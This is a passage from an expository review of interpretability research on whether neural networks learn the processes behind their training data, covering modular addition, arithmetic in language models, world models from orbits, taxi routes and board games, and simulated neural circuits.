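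A prime modulus such as 59 has no factors to use. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks do something similar but approximate. Each circle narrows the answer to a group of numbers near one another on that circle, and the right answer is the number in every group. They trained networks with one to four layers, with and without attention. In both clock and pizza networks, the input to nearly every first-layer neuron was close to a wave in one number plus a wave in the other. Across a wide range of training settings, they could replace neurons with fitted waves without reducing accuracy. The number of circles grew with the logarithm of the modulus, as they predicted, and with a modulus of 66 the networks tended to use circles that matched its factors.

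They accept that the circuits carrying out this algorithm may still differ, just as two programmers can implement the same search procedure with different data structures. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by much the same team, makes the stronger claim that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. The team downloaded the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained and compared how the inputs to their first-layer neurons were arranged. The supposed clock had the same disc shape as the pizza. Its neurons also responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a mark of the pizza. A comparison based on 703 training runs found almost no difference between the two kinds of attention in where neurons responded most.

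Zhong and colleagues looked at the output scores and how they respond to small changes in the inputs, while the later work concentrated on how neurons arrange the inputs in the first layer. Two networks could share that arrangement and combine the inputs differently afterwards. The result of removing circles still stands. Removing them makes one network fail on opposite pairs but not the other, so anyone who wants to predict how a damaged network will fail has to distinguish the two, whatever we call them. However, neither network adds the numbers and subtracts the modulus, as the computer does.

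At a still finer level, almost every trained network is different. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that frequencies compete within each neuron during training, and that which one dominates depends on their random starting sizes and alignments. Two networks with the same design and data can therefore end up with different circles.

### Addition in language models

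Language models learn to add from sums in text, and nobody knows how each writer got the answer. Some may have added on paper, and others may have remembered the answer or copied it from a calculator, so there is no single original process to compare the model with.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. They used problems such as 226 − 68, with numbers small enough for the model to produce the whole answer as one token, and kept only those that the model solved correctly. To find the circuit, they replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different problem, and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed.

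A few attention heads, the units that move information between positions, copied the numbers and the operation to the end of the problem. Neurons in the middle and later layers then produced the answer there. In the smaller Llama model, a probe could read the answer reliably at that position from layer 16 onwards. When the researchers set every component outside the circuit to its average activity, the circuit kept 96% of the model's performance. In the layers that produced the answer, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough.

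Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. One was active for subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it slightly raised the score of the right answer, 158, along with the scores of many wrong ones. The model picks the right answer because many such neurons raise its score and fewer raise the score of any other number. Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation into types defined by such patterns. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or stored answers.

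In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized models and reached a different conclusion, inferring that all three use the clock algorithm. The models represent each number as a point on a generalised helix, a set of circles stretched along a line. A number's position along the line reflects its size, and its angles reflect remainders, such as its last digit. Interventions showed that the models use the helix when adding and subtracting. In the model they traced layer by layer, neurons in layers 14 to 18 turn the helices for the two numbers into a helix for their sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn that into an answer. A formula with nine parameters fitted the activity at some layers better than a general statistical summary with 27 dimensions.

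That inference goes further than the evidence. A helix for the sum shows what the model has computed by that point, but not how. The pizza algorithm also ends with the angle of the sum, so finding that angle doesn't show whether the model used the pizza or the clock algorithm.

The disagreement with Nikankin and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because the same neuron can fit both accounts. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 5 follows a simple heuristic, but it also responds to an angle on a circle that repeats every ten numbers. A neuron that responds to answers from 150 to 180 could be responding to a position along the number line. The remaining dispute is whether these neurons work together as parts of one organised procedure or are mostly unrelated.

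Work from 2026 suggests that at least one model adds by an organised procedure. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traced 10,000 sums of numbers from 0 to 99 through a version of Llama 3.1 8B and found neurons that track the answer's last digit, its tens digit and whether it is odd or even. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes Feucht and colleagues' finding that Llama 3.1 8B reuses one addition mechanism for ordinary numbers, months, weekdays and times of day. Unrelated rules for particular sums would not transfer so easily. The mechanism consists of circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 numbers.

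*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, gives the example of asking Llama which month comes six months after August. A person might picture the months in a circle and look across to February. Llama uses its decimal adder to add 6 to 8, August's number, and then has to convert 14 into February. The small networks did the reverse, turning ordinary-looking sums into movements round a clock.

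With these circles, a network can add 47 and 38 correctly without carrying a 1. On the circle that repeats every 100 numbers, 85 is 3.6° from 84 and 86, so a slightly noisy reading gives only the rough size of the answer. On the circle that repeats every ten, neighbouring digits are 36° apart, so the angle clearly shows that the last digit is 5. If the rough reading puts the answer in the eighties, only 85 fits both readings.

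Longer sums force a model to deal with carries, because it writes the answer in several pieces, starting from the left. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, report that language models look only one digit ahead to decide whether a carry is coming. In 245 + 157, the hundreds add to 3 and the tens to 9, but the units add to 12, which raises the tens to 10 and the hundreds to 4. A model that looks only at the tens can't tell whether to begin with 3 or 4. This shortcut works fairly well for two numbers but fails for more, because the carries become larger and harder to predict. A child who works from right to left never has to guess a carry, so these errors suggest that the models use a different process.

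Some small transformers trained only on addition, with each digit given separately, do learn to carry. Different parts of the network add the digits, detect the carries and apply them. Whether a network learns the schoolbook method seems to depend a good deal on how the problem is presented.

### A model's account of its own arithmetic

Language models can also answer questions about how they did a sum. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two parallel paths. One estimated the answer, and the other computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so an estimate that places the answer between 88 and 97 is enough to identify it as 95.

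When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. This described its own computation poorly, but accurately predicted what a person would write in reply. The model learned to explain addition from people's explanations and to add by whatever steps produced the right numbers, and predicting text does not require the explanation to match the steps.

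A predictor's statement that it works like a person is therefore weak evidence that it does. The tracing method analyses a simplified replacement for parts of the model, so it can miss some of what the original does. The finding concerns answers the model gives in one step. If a model first writes out its working column by column, any carried 1 it writes becomes part of its input, and the model may well use it.

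### Whether a circuit has only one explanation

All of these accounts depend on inferring what a network does from a description that fits it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested that inference on networks small enough for them to check almost every possible explanation. Their main example had two layers of three neurons each between its inputs and its output, and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and accept either.

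The researchers tried every circuit within the network and found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit's neurons could be consistently interpreted as logical steps in 536 ways. The researchers also took two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that matched the steps of each. A match was perfect if changing the neurons affected the network's output exactly as changing the corresponding step affected the algorithm's. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms, so causal interventions were not enough to single out one algorithm.

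The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logical tasks reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that tiny networks may not be representative of language models. XOR is also unusually easy to fit with many different explanations, because it has only four input combinations and two possible outputs. An explanation of addition modulo 113 has to fit 12,769 input pairs and 113 possible answers, so far fewer wrong explanations will fit by accident. Redundancy in language models is a further difficulty. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) cites earlier findings that backup attention heads take over when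 researchers disable the main ones, and that later layers can compensate for missing earlier ones.

Showing that a network uses a different process from the one that produced its data requires evidence that the original process doesn't fit, even if several other explanations do. This evidence is strong for the network of Nanda and colleagues, because ten directions account for its answers and each varies as a wave with the sum. The studies of language models mostly show that some other description fits well, which doesn't rule out carrying. A better test would also look for a variable that acts as the carried 1.

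Even if researchers clearly found no carried 1 in the model, they would have shown only that it differs from people who carry. Ada carries, but Ben rounds, and most adults remember that 7 + 8 is 15. People also estimate the size of an answer, and some check the last digit separately, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to do.

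## Sequence models trained on orbits, street routes and board games

Records of planetary orbits, taxi routes and board games leave out something that helps determine what happens next, such as a planet's velocity, the street map or the arrangement of discs on the board. Researchers have trained transformers on such records and then looked for a world model, meaning an internal representation of the missing information. Computer programs generated most of the records, so the researchers knew the generating process in full.

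### Retraining an orbit predictor

Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between a planet and its sun as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems. They trained a transformer to predict each planet's next position from the earlier ones. On new solar systems its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, meaning that they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions.

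Forecasting orbits this well doesn't require Newton's law. It is enough to know that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, as Johannes Kepler had already found. Newton's law explains the ellipses and also applies to other problems. To find out whether the network had learned Newton's law, the team trained it further on small new tasks and studied how it generalised. A few examples fit many rules, so a network's answers to new cases depend on which cases it already tends to treat as similar. The team calls this method the inductive bias probe, but it doesn't read internal activity, so it isn't a probe in the sense used so far.

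The simplest version uses a marker that moves along a row of five squares, starting from the first. A network learns to predict sequences of the moves left, right and stay. The researchers then give each square a random label, 0 or 1. They train the network a little further on some sequences, each given the label of its final square, and record the labels it gives to other sequences. They repeat this many times, each time starting from the original network with new random labels. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end on the second square, so a network that tracks the marker should always give them the same label. Sequences that end on different squares should often get different labels. Each of these properties gets a score, where 1 is perfect and 0 means the network's labels carry no information about the square.

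A transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same square alike and 0.68 for telling different squares apart, even though its top prediction for the next move was always legal. An LSTM, a type of RNN, scored higher, at 0.78 and 0.92, perhaps because its internal state can track the marker from move to move.

For the planets, the labels were numbers calculated from the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Across 100 such tasks, the network often gave similar answers for planets in very different states and different answers for planets in similar states.

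The team then trained the network to give the force on a planet from its trajectory. After learning from 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the others poorly. They also trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. For five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't involve the distance. The search returned Newton's law every time for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

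The network probably doesn't use the strange formulas as laws, since the search returns its best fit even when no simple formula fits well. Missing information may explain part of the failure across solar systems. A planet's mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, so the trajectory contains little information about that mass. But the force is proportional to the mass, and the comparison model received the mass directly. This explanation works less well for our solar system, where each planet's mass is fixed and the network could have learned it from the training examples.

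### Three changes to the orbit predictor

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the network had not learned Newton's law. They changed how a transformer receives positions, how it handles errors and how much of the past it can use, and examined its internal activity with linear probes.

The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token. Each token started out as a random list of numbers, so the network had to learn which positions were close together. When Liu and colleagues used linear probes to read the coordinates from the trained network's tokens, they got an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. They argue that a network without an accurate map cannot work out distances, and so cannot work out the force. The network predicted positions so well that it must have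 had finer information about them in some form, and Liu and colleagues accept that it could have stored a map that linear probes miss.

In smaller experiments on sine waves, the map improved with more data and fewer bins. Under the fitted trend, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. A simpler solution is to give the network the coordinates as continuous numbers, which already contain the map.

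Continuous coordinates cause a different problem. When a network forecasts a whole orbit, each prediction becomes an input for the next, and small errors build up until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off into space. This may be why bins worked better for Vafa and colleagues. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training so that the network learned to predict well from imperfect inputs. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better forecasts than bins for every amount of data they tried.

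These two changes were still not enough for a network to learn Newton's law. A network that could use 100 past positions represented the shape and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, compared with about 0.9 for the force. It appeared to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue the curve.

The third change was to let the network use only the last two positions. For a short enough time step Δt, these are all that Newton's laws require:

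next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The R² for the force rose to about 0.999, and for the ellipse it fell to about 0.9.

The bins may have made the force harder to compute, but removing them was not enough to produce a Newtonian network. When a long record was available, training favoured Kepler's method, which was less sensitive to noise and so gave more accurate forecasts. Reducing the prediction error therefore moved the network further from the process that generated the data. Liu and colleagues got a Newtonian network by limiting its input to two positions, a number they chose because they already knew the form of Newton's equation. Someone studying a system with unknown laws would not know how much information to withhold.

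Their task was also easier. Every sun had the same mass and the planets' masses had no effect, so a network given two positions had to work out little besides the acceleration. The probes show that the network encodes the force, but not that it uses it. Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newtonian network would predict better in situations unlike its training data.

### The street map implied by taxi routes

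An earlier paper, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024), tested whether a network could learn the streets of Manhattan from directions alone. The team represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and used records of taxi rides to choose starting points and destinations. Each training example listed a start, a destination and a series of turns such as north or south-west. The team trained one transformer on the shortest routes, one on routes that were shortest after small random changes to the street lengths, and one on random walks. For new pairs of places, between 96% and 99% of the transformers' routes were valid, and 97% of the first transformer's routes were the shortest possible.

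The researchers use a version of Connect-4 to show that valid moves can be weak evidence of a map. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A model that always gives every column a probability of 1/7 has no information about the state of the board, but more than 99% of its moves are legal because columns are rarely full.

A better test looks further ahead. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, a network that tracks the taxi's position should allow the same continuations after both. The team checked whether continuations that were likely after one route were also likely after the other. A perfect map would score 1. The random-walk network scored 0.50 and the other two scored 0.10 or less.

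The researchers also reconstructed a map from routes that the random-walk network generated. Their program invented a street only when a route required it. The map still contained streets that pointed the wrong way for their labels or passed over other streets. When they put random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors, the resulting map looked much closer to Manhattan. They concluded that the network's underlying map was incoherent.

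Detours exposed the same weakness in the shortest-route network. Its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69% when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, and to 8% when they replaced 10%. The random-walk network was much more robust. With three quarters of its turns replaced, it still completed 74% of routes when the replacements were random legal turns and 51% when they were the legal turns it had rated least likely.

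### Inside the taxi network

This evidence came from the networks' outputs, except for an ordinary probe of the taxi's current position. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas later examined the random-walk network's internal activity in *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) and found an accurate map. For each intersection, they calculated a direction from the network's average activity when the taxi was there. These directions identified 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy on new rides.

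They then tested whether the network used them by moving the taxi internally:

h′ = h + 1.5 u(new intersection) − 1.5 u(old intersection)

The researchers substituted an intersection one turn from the destination. In 93% of 200 test cases, the network then chose the turn that would reach the destination from there. It never chose that turn without the substitution, and it chose it in 8% of cases when the researchers substituted random intersections. To test the streets, they inserted an intersection and gave the network a turn. For 76.6% of streets, the signal for the correct next intersection then grew more than any other.

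The network represents thousands of intersections as overlapping directions, with 90% of their variation in only 244 dimensions. If the signal for the taxi's true position weakens, the signal for a different intersection can dominate and lead the network to treat an illegal turn as legal. This happened most when the taxi had made at least 60 moves but was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the routes used to reconstruct the map. Random errors would have been spread more evenly, which may be why they produced a better map in the earlier study. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct position, the share of routes without illegal turns rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success on detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%.

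They also checked 146 of the route pairs that ended at the same intersection. In every pair, the network's activity indicated the correct intersection after both routes, including in the 94 pairs that failed the continuation test. Moving the destination further away lowered the score from 0.983 to 0.167, while the position indicated by the network's activity remained correct almost every time. The test therefore measured how hard the rest of the journey was, as well as whether the network tracked its position.

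In the networks that learned from efficient routes, far fewer intersections could be identified by the same standard, only 12.7% in the shortest-route network and 17.1% in the one with altered street lengths. Both networks had usable information about the destination's direction. A probe in the earlier study had read the current intersection with more than 90% accuracy overall, so the result depends partly on the method and measure. The networks may store positions in a form that the newer method misses. But the newer results are consistent with the networks' failures on detours. The program that produced their data searched a complete map for the shortest route, while the shortest-route network seems to have reproduced the program's answers using a poor map and good information about the destination's direction.

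Even the random-walk network doesn't work quite like a random walker. A random walker has no destination, and the one in the record is just where the walk ended. But the record lists this endpoint first, so a network can use it to predict the turns better. Beckmann and colleagues found that this network also represents the direction of the destination. When they removed this "goal compass", the network still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

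### Board states in Othello and chess

Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on lists of moves from games in which a program played random legal moves. The model never received a board or the rules, but more than 99% of its predicted moves were legal.

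The researchers could read the board from the network's activity with non-linear probes. When they altered the activity until the probe's output changed for a single square, the network's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board. Linear probes at first had error rates above 20% when labelling discs black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that they were over 99% accurate when the labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. Adding a vector to the activity in each layer was then enough to change a disc in the network's representation of the board.

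These studies show that Othello-GPT uses a representation of the board to choose its moves. Whether a network does this depends on its training data. The taxi study by Vafa and colleagues also tested two Othello networks, one trained on random games and the other on human championship games. Both did about equally well at predicting legal moves and when probed for a representation of the board. But when the researchers replaced some of the networks' moves with other legal ones, the network trained on random games still produced near-perfect games, whereas the one trained on championship games failed immediately. Championship players avoid bad moves, so their games contain less evidence about which moves are legal.

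In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess networks and played legal moves against them to provoke illegal replies. Every network made an illegal reply in at least some games. For a network trained in the usual way on 10 million random games, choosing the moves most likely to provoke an illegal reply worked in 97.2% of games, and random legal moves worked in 67.3%. Choosing moves that made a probe's reading of the board as wrong as possible worked in only 54.1%. If the network had relied on the board that the probe read, these moves should have provoked more illegal replies than random ones. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their networks this board has no causal role in the next move. Their probes read only the last layer, so a network could still have used a board representation in earlier layers.

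### One rule or many

A program that plays Othello updates the board after each move by applying the same rule for trapping discs everywhere on the board. Othello-GPT cannot quite do this, because its representation of the board is complete only in the middle layers, too late for the earlier layers to use it as a starting point for the next move. The network has to work out the board again from the list of moves.

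OthelloGPT seems to track the board partly with local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron from earlier work that follows one such rule. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule covers only part of the board and doesn't check who owned the discs, so it will sometimes be wrong and other neurons have to correct it.

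Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically and found that short rules about the board described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 well. They then switched off the neurons that responded to a particular line of discs that made a square legal. Away from the centre of the board, the square's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.76% when a different line made it legal. These neurons affect the prediction, but in about two thirds of cases the square kept more than a tenth of its original probability. Singh and colleagues infer that the network also has other ways to predict moves.

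This resembles the "bag of heuristics" that researchers found in language models' arithmetic. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) points out that a network can also combine heuristics with a representation of the whole board. That representation seems fairly general. *MetaOthello* (2026) studied networks trained on more than one version of the game and found that a probe fitted to the classic game could be used to change the network's representation of the board in a variant almost as effectively as the variant's own probe.

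The network's rules are not perfect, however. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured how much probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves. It was low throughout but rose as the game went on, reaching 7.1% at move 58. A program that applies the actual rules would give illegal moves no probability.

The inductive bias probe gives a different picture of Othello networks. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on Othello moves, gave every board a random label and retrained the network on some of the labelled boards. It scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had improved neither score. The retrained networks tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained a network to reconstruct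 the board, the result was often wrong but still allowed the correct legal moves.

These results are consistent with the experiments in which researchers changed a disc inside Othello-GPT. Those experiments show what a network uses to predict the next move, while retraining shows what it readily reuses for another task. A network may compute a whole board in its middle layers but learn a new task from the list of legal moves it computes afterwards. Poor results after retraining are therefore a good reason not to rely on a network for new tasks, but weaker evidence about how it does its original task.

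## Networks trained to copy simulated neurons and brain circuits

Neuroscientists often train a recurrent neural network to reproduce recordings from a brain and then study the network, because they can inspect all its connections and rerun it as often as they like. Their findings apply to the brain only if the network works in a similar way, which is hard to check in real tissue.

Researchers can run a recovery test on a simulated circuit instead. In the teacher-student version, they build a network with known connections (the teacher) and record its activity as if it were brain tissue. They then fit a second network (the student) to the recording and compare the internal workings of the two networks. Almost all the evidence below comes from simulations.

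### Two circuits that keep a running total

Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024), in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, began with integrators, which are circuits that add up an input over time. The brain uses one to keep the eyes still. Brief signals tell the eyes to move, and the integrator turns them into a steady signal that holds the eyes in their new position. A single neuron cannot do this, because its activity fades too fast. Its time constant τ is the time its activity takes to fall to about 37% of its starting value. Both of the circuits that the team studied obey the equation

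τ dz/dt = −z + Jz + bu

where z lists the activity of every neuron, u is the input, b gives the strength with which each neuron receives it, and J contains the connections between neurons. The term −z makes activity fade, and Jz is the effect of the neurons on one another.

The first circuit is a line attractor. Some patterns of activity come out of the connections with the same shape, multiplied by a number λ, which is the pattern's eigenvalue. A pattern of this kind fades with a time constant of

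τ / (1 − λ)

If a pattern's eigenvalue, λ, is 0, the pattern lasts no longer than a lone neuron's activity. If λ is 0.9, it lasts ten times as long, and if λ is 1, it never fades. In a line attractor, one pattern has an eigenvalue very close to 1, and all the others have much smaller eigenvalues. That one pattern can persist at any strength while the rest die away, so the states that the circuit settles into (its attractor) form a line. Input moves the activity along the line, and the activity's position is the running total of the input.

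The second circuit is a feedforward chain, in which each stage excites the next. Activity in each stage fades within about τ, but a signal takes about 100τ to pass through 100 stages, and the circuit can add up the activity in all of them. No pattern excites itself, so every eigenvalue is 0. Each stage can be a pattern spread over many neurons, which makes the chain hard to see in a recording. A chain tolerates errors in connection strength better than a line attractor, whose running total decays if the top eigenvalue is slightly below 1 and grows without limit if it is slightly above.

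The team recorded 5% of the neurons in each circuit while it added up an input. They fitted each recording with a model that had five hidden variables, fixed weights for how these influence one another, and a formula that turns them into the activity of the recorded neurons. Both models reproduced the recordings very well. The team then calculated a score that other researchers had used to identify line attractors:

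score = log₂(longest time constant / second-longest time constant)

A score above 1 means the slowest pattern lasts more than twice as long as the next one, which those researchers took as a sign of an approximate line attractor. Both models scored above 6, so their slowest patterns lasted more than 64 times as long as the next. That sign was correct for the line attractor, but the chain's true time constants all equal τ, so its true score is 0.

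The score comes from a 2023 study by Nair and colleagues, which reported that a line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state. The result for the chain shows that this score can't distinguish a line attractor from a chain, but it doesn't show that they were wrong.

The fitted model's small size is part of the problem. With five variables and a fixed τ, a chain could hold a signal for only about 5τ, so a model this size needs a large eigenvalue to reproduce a longer memory. Researchers usually make this worse by choosing the smallest number of hidden variables that accounts for most of the variance in the recording, which for these two circuits would be at most two.

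### How unrecorded neurons lengthen the student's time constants

To find out exactly what goes wrong, Qian and colleagues studied a simpler case. Random noise drives the teacher, and the student has one unit for each recorded neuron. If the teacher's connections are B and the recording is very long, the best estimate of the student's connections is

A = P B S Pᵀ (P S Pᵀ + ρI)⁻¹

Here P picks out the recorded neurons, S describes how the activity of each pair of neurons varies together, ρ is a penalty on large weights, and I is the identity matrix. If the researchers record every neuron and make the penalty negligible, the formula reduces to A = B and the student is a perfect copy. If they record only some of the neurons, it becomes

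A = B_rr + B_rh S_hr S_rr⁻¹

where r stands for recorded neurons and h for hidden ones. B_rr contains the true connections among the recorded neurons. The other term is the influence of the hidden neurons on the recorded ones, multiplied by the weights that best predict hidden activity from recorded activity. The student has no hidden neurons, so the fit assigns their influence to recorded neurons with similar activity.

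In a chain of two neurons where we record only the second, the recorded neuron has no connection to itself, so its time constant is τ. But because the hidden neuron excites it and their activity is correlated, the formula gives the student a connection from the recorded neuron to itself. This connection has a weight of 1/3, which raises the time constant to 1.5τ. With 100 hidden neurons upstream, the weight is 0.91 and the time constant 11.3τ. The team's slides call this connection a "spurious autapse" (an autapse is a synapse from a neuron onto itself). Their paper proves that its weight approaches 1 as the chain grows and the number of recorded neurons stays fixed. In the student, one neuron exciting itself produces the slowness that came from the signal passing through many neurons in the original chain.

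The errors are much less serious when the teacher's connections are symmetric, meaning that any two neurons influence each other equally. The student's largest eigenvalue then never exceeds the teacher's, so the fit cannot produce a time constant longer than the true maximum. The student also retains a real line attractor. If the teacher's top eigenvalue is 1 − ε and its slow pattern involves many neurons, the student's top eigenvalue falls short of 1 by roughly ε times the ratio of all neurons to recorded ones. For an ε of 0.001 and a 5% sample, this is about 0.02. The longest time constant could then fall from 1,000τ to about 50τ, which may still be far longer than the others.

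When a symmetric circuit has no slow pattern, a student network trained to copy it has none either, so these methods do not find line attractors everywhere. But researchers would expect both a line attractor and a long chain to score high, so a high score can show that a circuit retains information for a long time without showing how.

Simulated low-rank circuits, whose connections combine only a few patterns, caused the same problem as the chains. At 5% sampling, a circuit with two such patterns produced a student with a false line attractor, and one with three produced a false plane of persistent states. In nonlinear circuits, some students had false limit cycles, which are loops of activity that repeat for ever. All four fitting methods the team tried on these circuits gave the wrong attractors, and adding spare units to the student to represent unrecorded neurons did not fix the problem.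 Delay embedding did not appear to distinguish the two integrators either.

Recording more neurons reduces these errors and also makes reconstructions of a circuit's hidden dynamics more reliable. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) shows that a reconstruction from a very sparse sample of neurons can differ widely from the truth, even if researchers know the equations of those dynamics. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, which provides simulated circuits for recovery tests, cautions that a model can reconstruct the recorded activity well without capturing the dynamics.

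### Hidden gates in a simulated nerve cell

A model can have enough variables to represent the hidden state correctly and still get its dynamics wrong. The best-known hidden variables in neuroscience come from Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who published equations in 1952 for the electrical pulse in a squid's nerve fibre. The equations contain three quantities that they could not observe, m, h and n, which we can think of as the open fractions of three kinds of gate in the cell's membrane. When the voltage rises, m quickly opens the way for sodium, h closes it again more slowly, and n lets potassium out. Each gate x moves towards a level set by the voltage V:

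dx/dt = (x∞(V) − x) / τx(V)

Zang, Hao and Cai (2026), in *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, used the Hodgkin–Huxley equations to simulate 2,600 recordings. Some simulated current clamp, in which the experimenter sets the current and measures the voltage, and the rest simulated voltage clamp, in which the experimenter sets the voltage and measures the current. The team trained models to predict the response over 20 milliseconds from the current and voltage over the previous 15. The main model had between one and six hidden variables, each of which had to move towards a voltage-dependent level, as the gates in the equations do. This gave the model much of the right form, but the team did not give it the gates themselves, their number or their equations.

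They then put the trained models through four tests:

- **Response prediction:** does the model predict the current or voltage over the next 20 milliseconds?
- **State recovery:** can a formula fitted after training, which the team calls a chart, read the gates from the hidden variables and the voltage? The chart is a kind of probe.
- **Transfer:** does the same chart still work for kinds of stimulation that were not in the training data?
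- **Dynamics:** do the decoded gates change at the speed that the Hodgkin–Huxley equations require? The model determines how fast its hidden variables change, and the chart translates this into a speed for each gate.

Prediction error fell sharply as the number of hidden variables rose to three, the true number of gates. With three hidden variables, the average R² for the decoded gates was 0.995 on familiar kinds of stimulation but only 0.38 on new kinds. With six, it reached 0.84 on the new kinds.

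The fit to the dynamics was much worse, since two curves can stay close together and still have quite different slopes. On a shared set of voltage-clamp data, the R² for m was above 0.99 with three, five or six hidden variables. At the same points, the R² for the speed of m was 0.27 with three, 0.30 with five and 0.11 with six.

The score for m is also less impressive than it looks, because this gate follows the voltage so quickly that the voltage alone predicts it with an R² of 0.976. Adding the hidden variables still removed about 70% of the remaining error. Under current clamp, the R² for m was around 0.9 when the chart received the measured voltage, but between 0.41 and 0.57 when it received the model's own prediction of the voltage.

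Zang and colleagues split the error in a gate's speed into two parts:

speed error = (model's speed − Hodgkin–Huxley speed at the decoded value) − (decoded value − true value) / τx

The first part measures whether the model follows the right rule, given the gate values decoded from it with the chart. The second comes from small errors in those values. Because the second part is divided by the gate's time constant, it can be large for a fast gate like m. If the decoded value is 0.01 too high and the time constant is 0.1 milliseconds, this part is 0.1 per millisecond. With a time constant of 5 milliseconds, the same error would make it 0.002 per millisecond. The two parts can cancel or reinforce each other, so models whose gate values are decoded equally well can have very different speed errors.

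A low score for speed does not by itself show that the model follows a different rule for m, since small errors in the gate's value could explain some of it. In the true equations, the speed of m depends only on m and the voltage. The decoded speed also depended on the model's other hidden variables, which is more direct evidence of a different rule. Including those variables raised the R² for predicting the decoded speed by about 0.15. The decoded gates also jumped whenever the experimenter switched the voltage, whereas real gates take time to move. But the voltage is one of the chart's inputs, so the jumps may come from the chart and not from the model.

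The test can detect the right dynamics. When the team disguised the true gates with reversible formulas, the R² for the speed of m was 0.995 for one disguise and 0.970 for the other. Even the strongest predictor in the study, a sequence model called S4D, decoded m with an R² of 0.993 but its speed with an R² of only 0.41.

The team compared two versions of a method that searches for equations, only one of which received the current or voltage that the experimenter set. Both versions decoded the gates about equally well on new kinds of stimulation, but the one with this input predicted rates of change under voltage clamp better. Its R² was 0.63, while the other version's was −0.12, which is worse than always guessing the average.

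### A simulated zebrafish with a known wiring diagram

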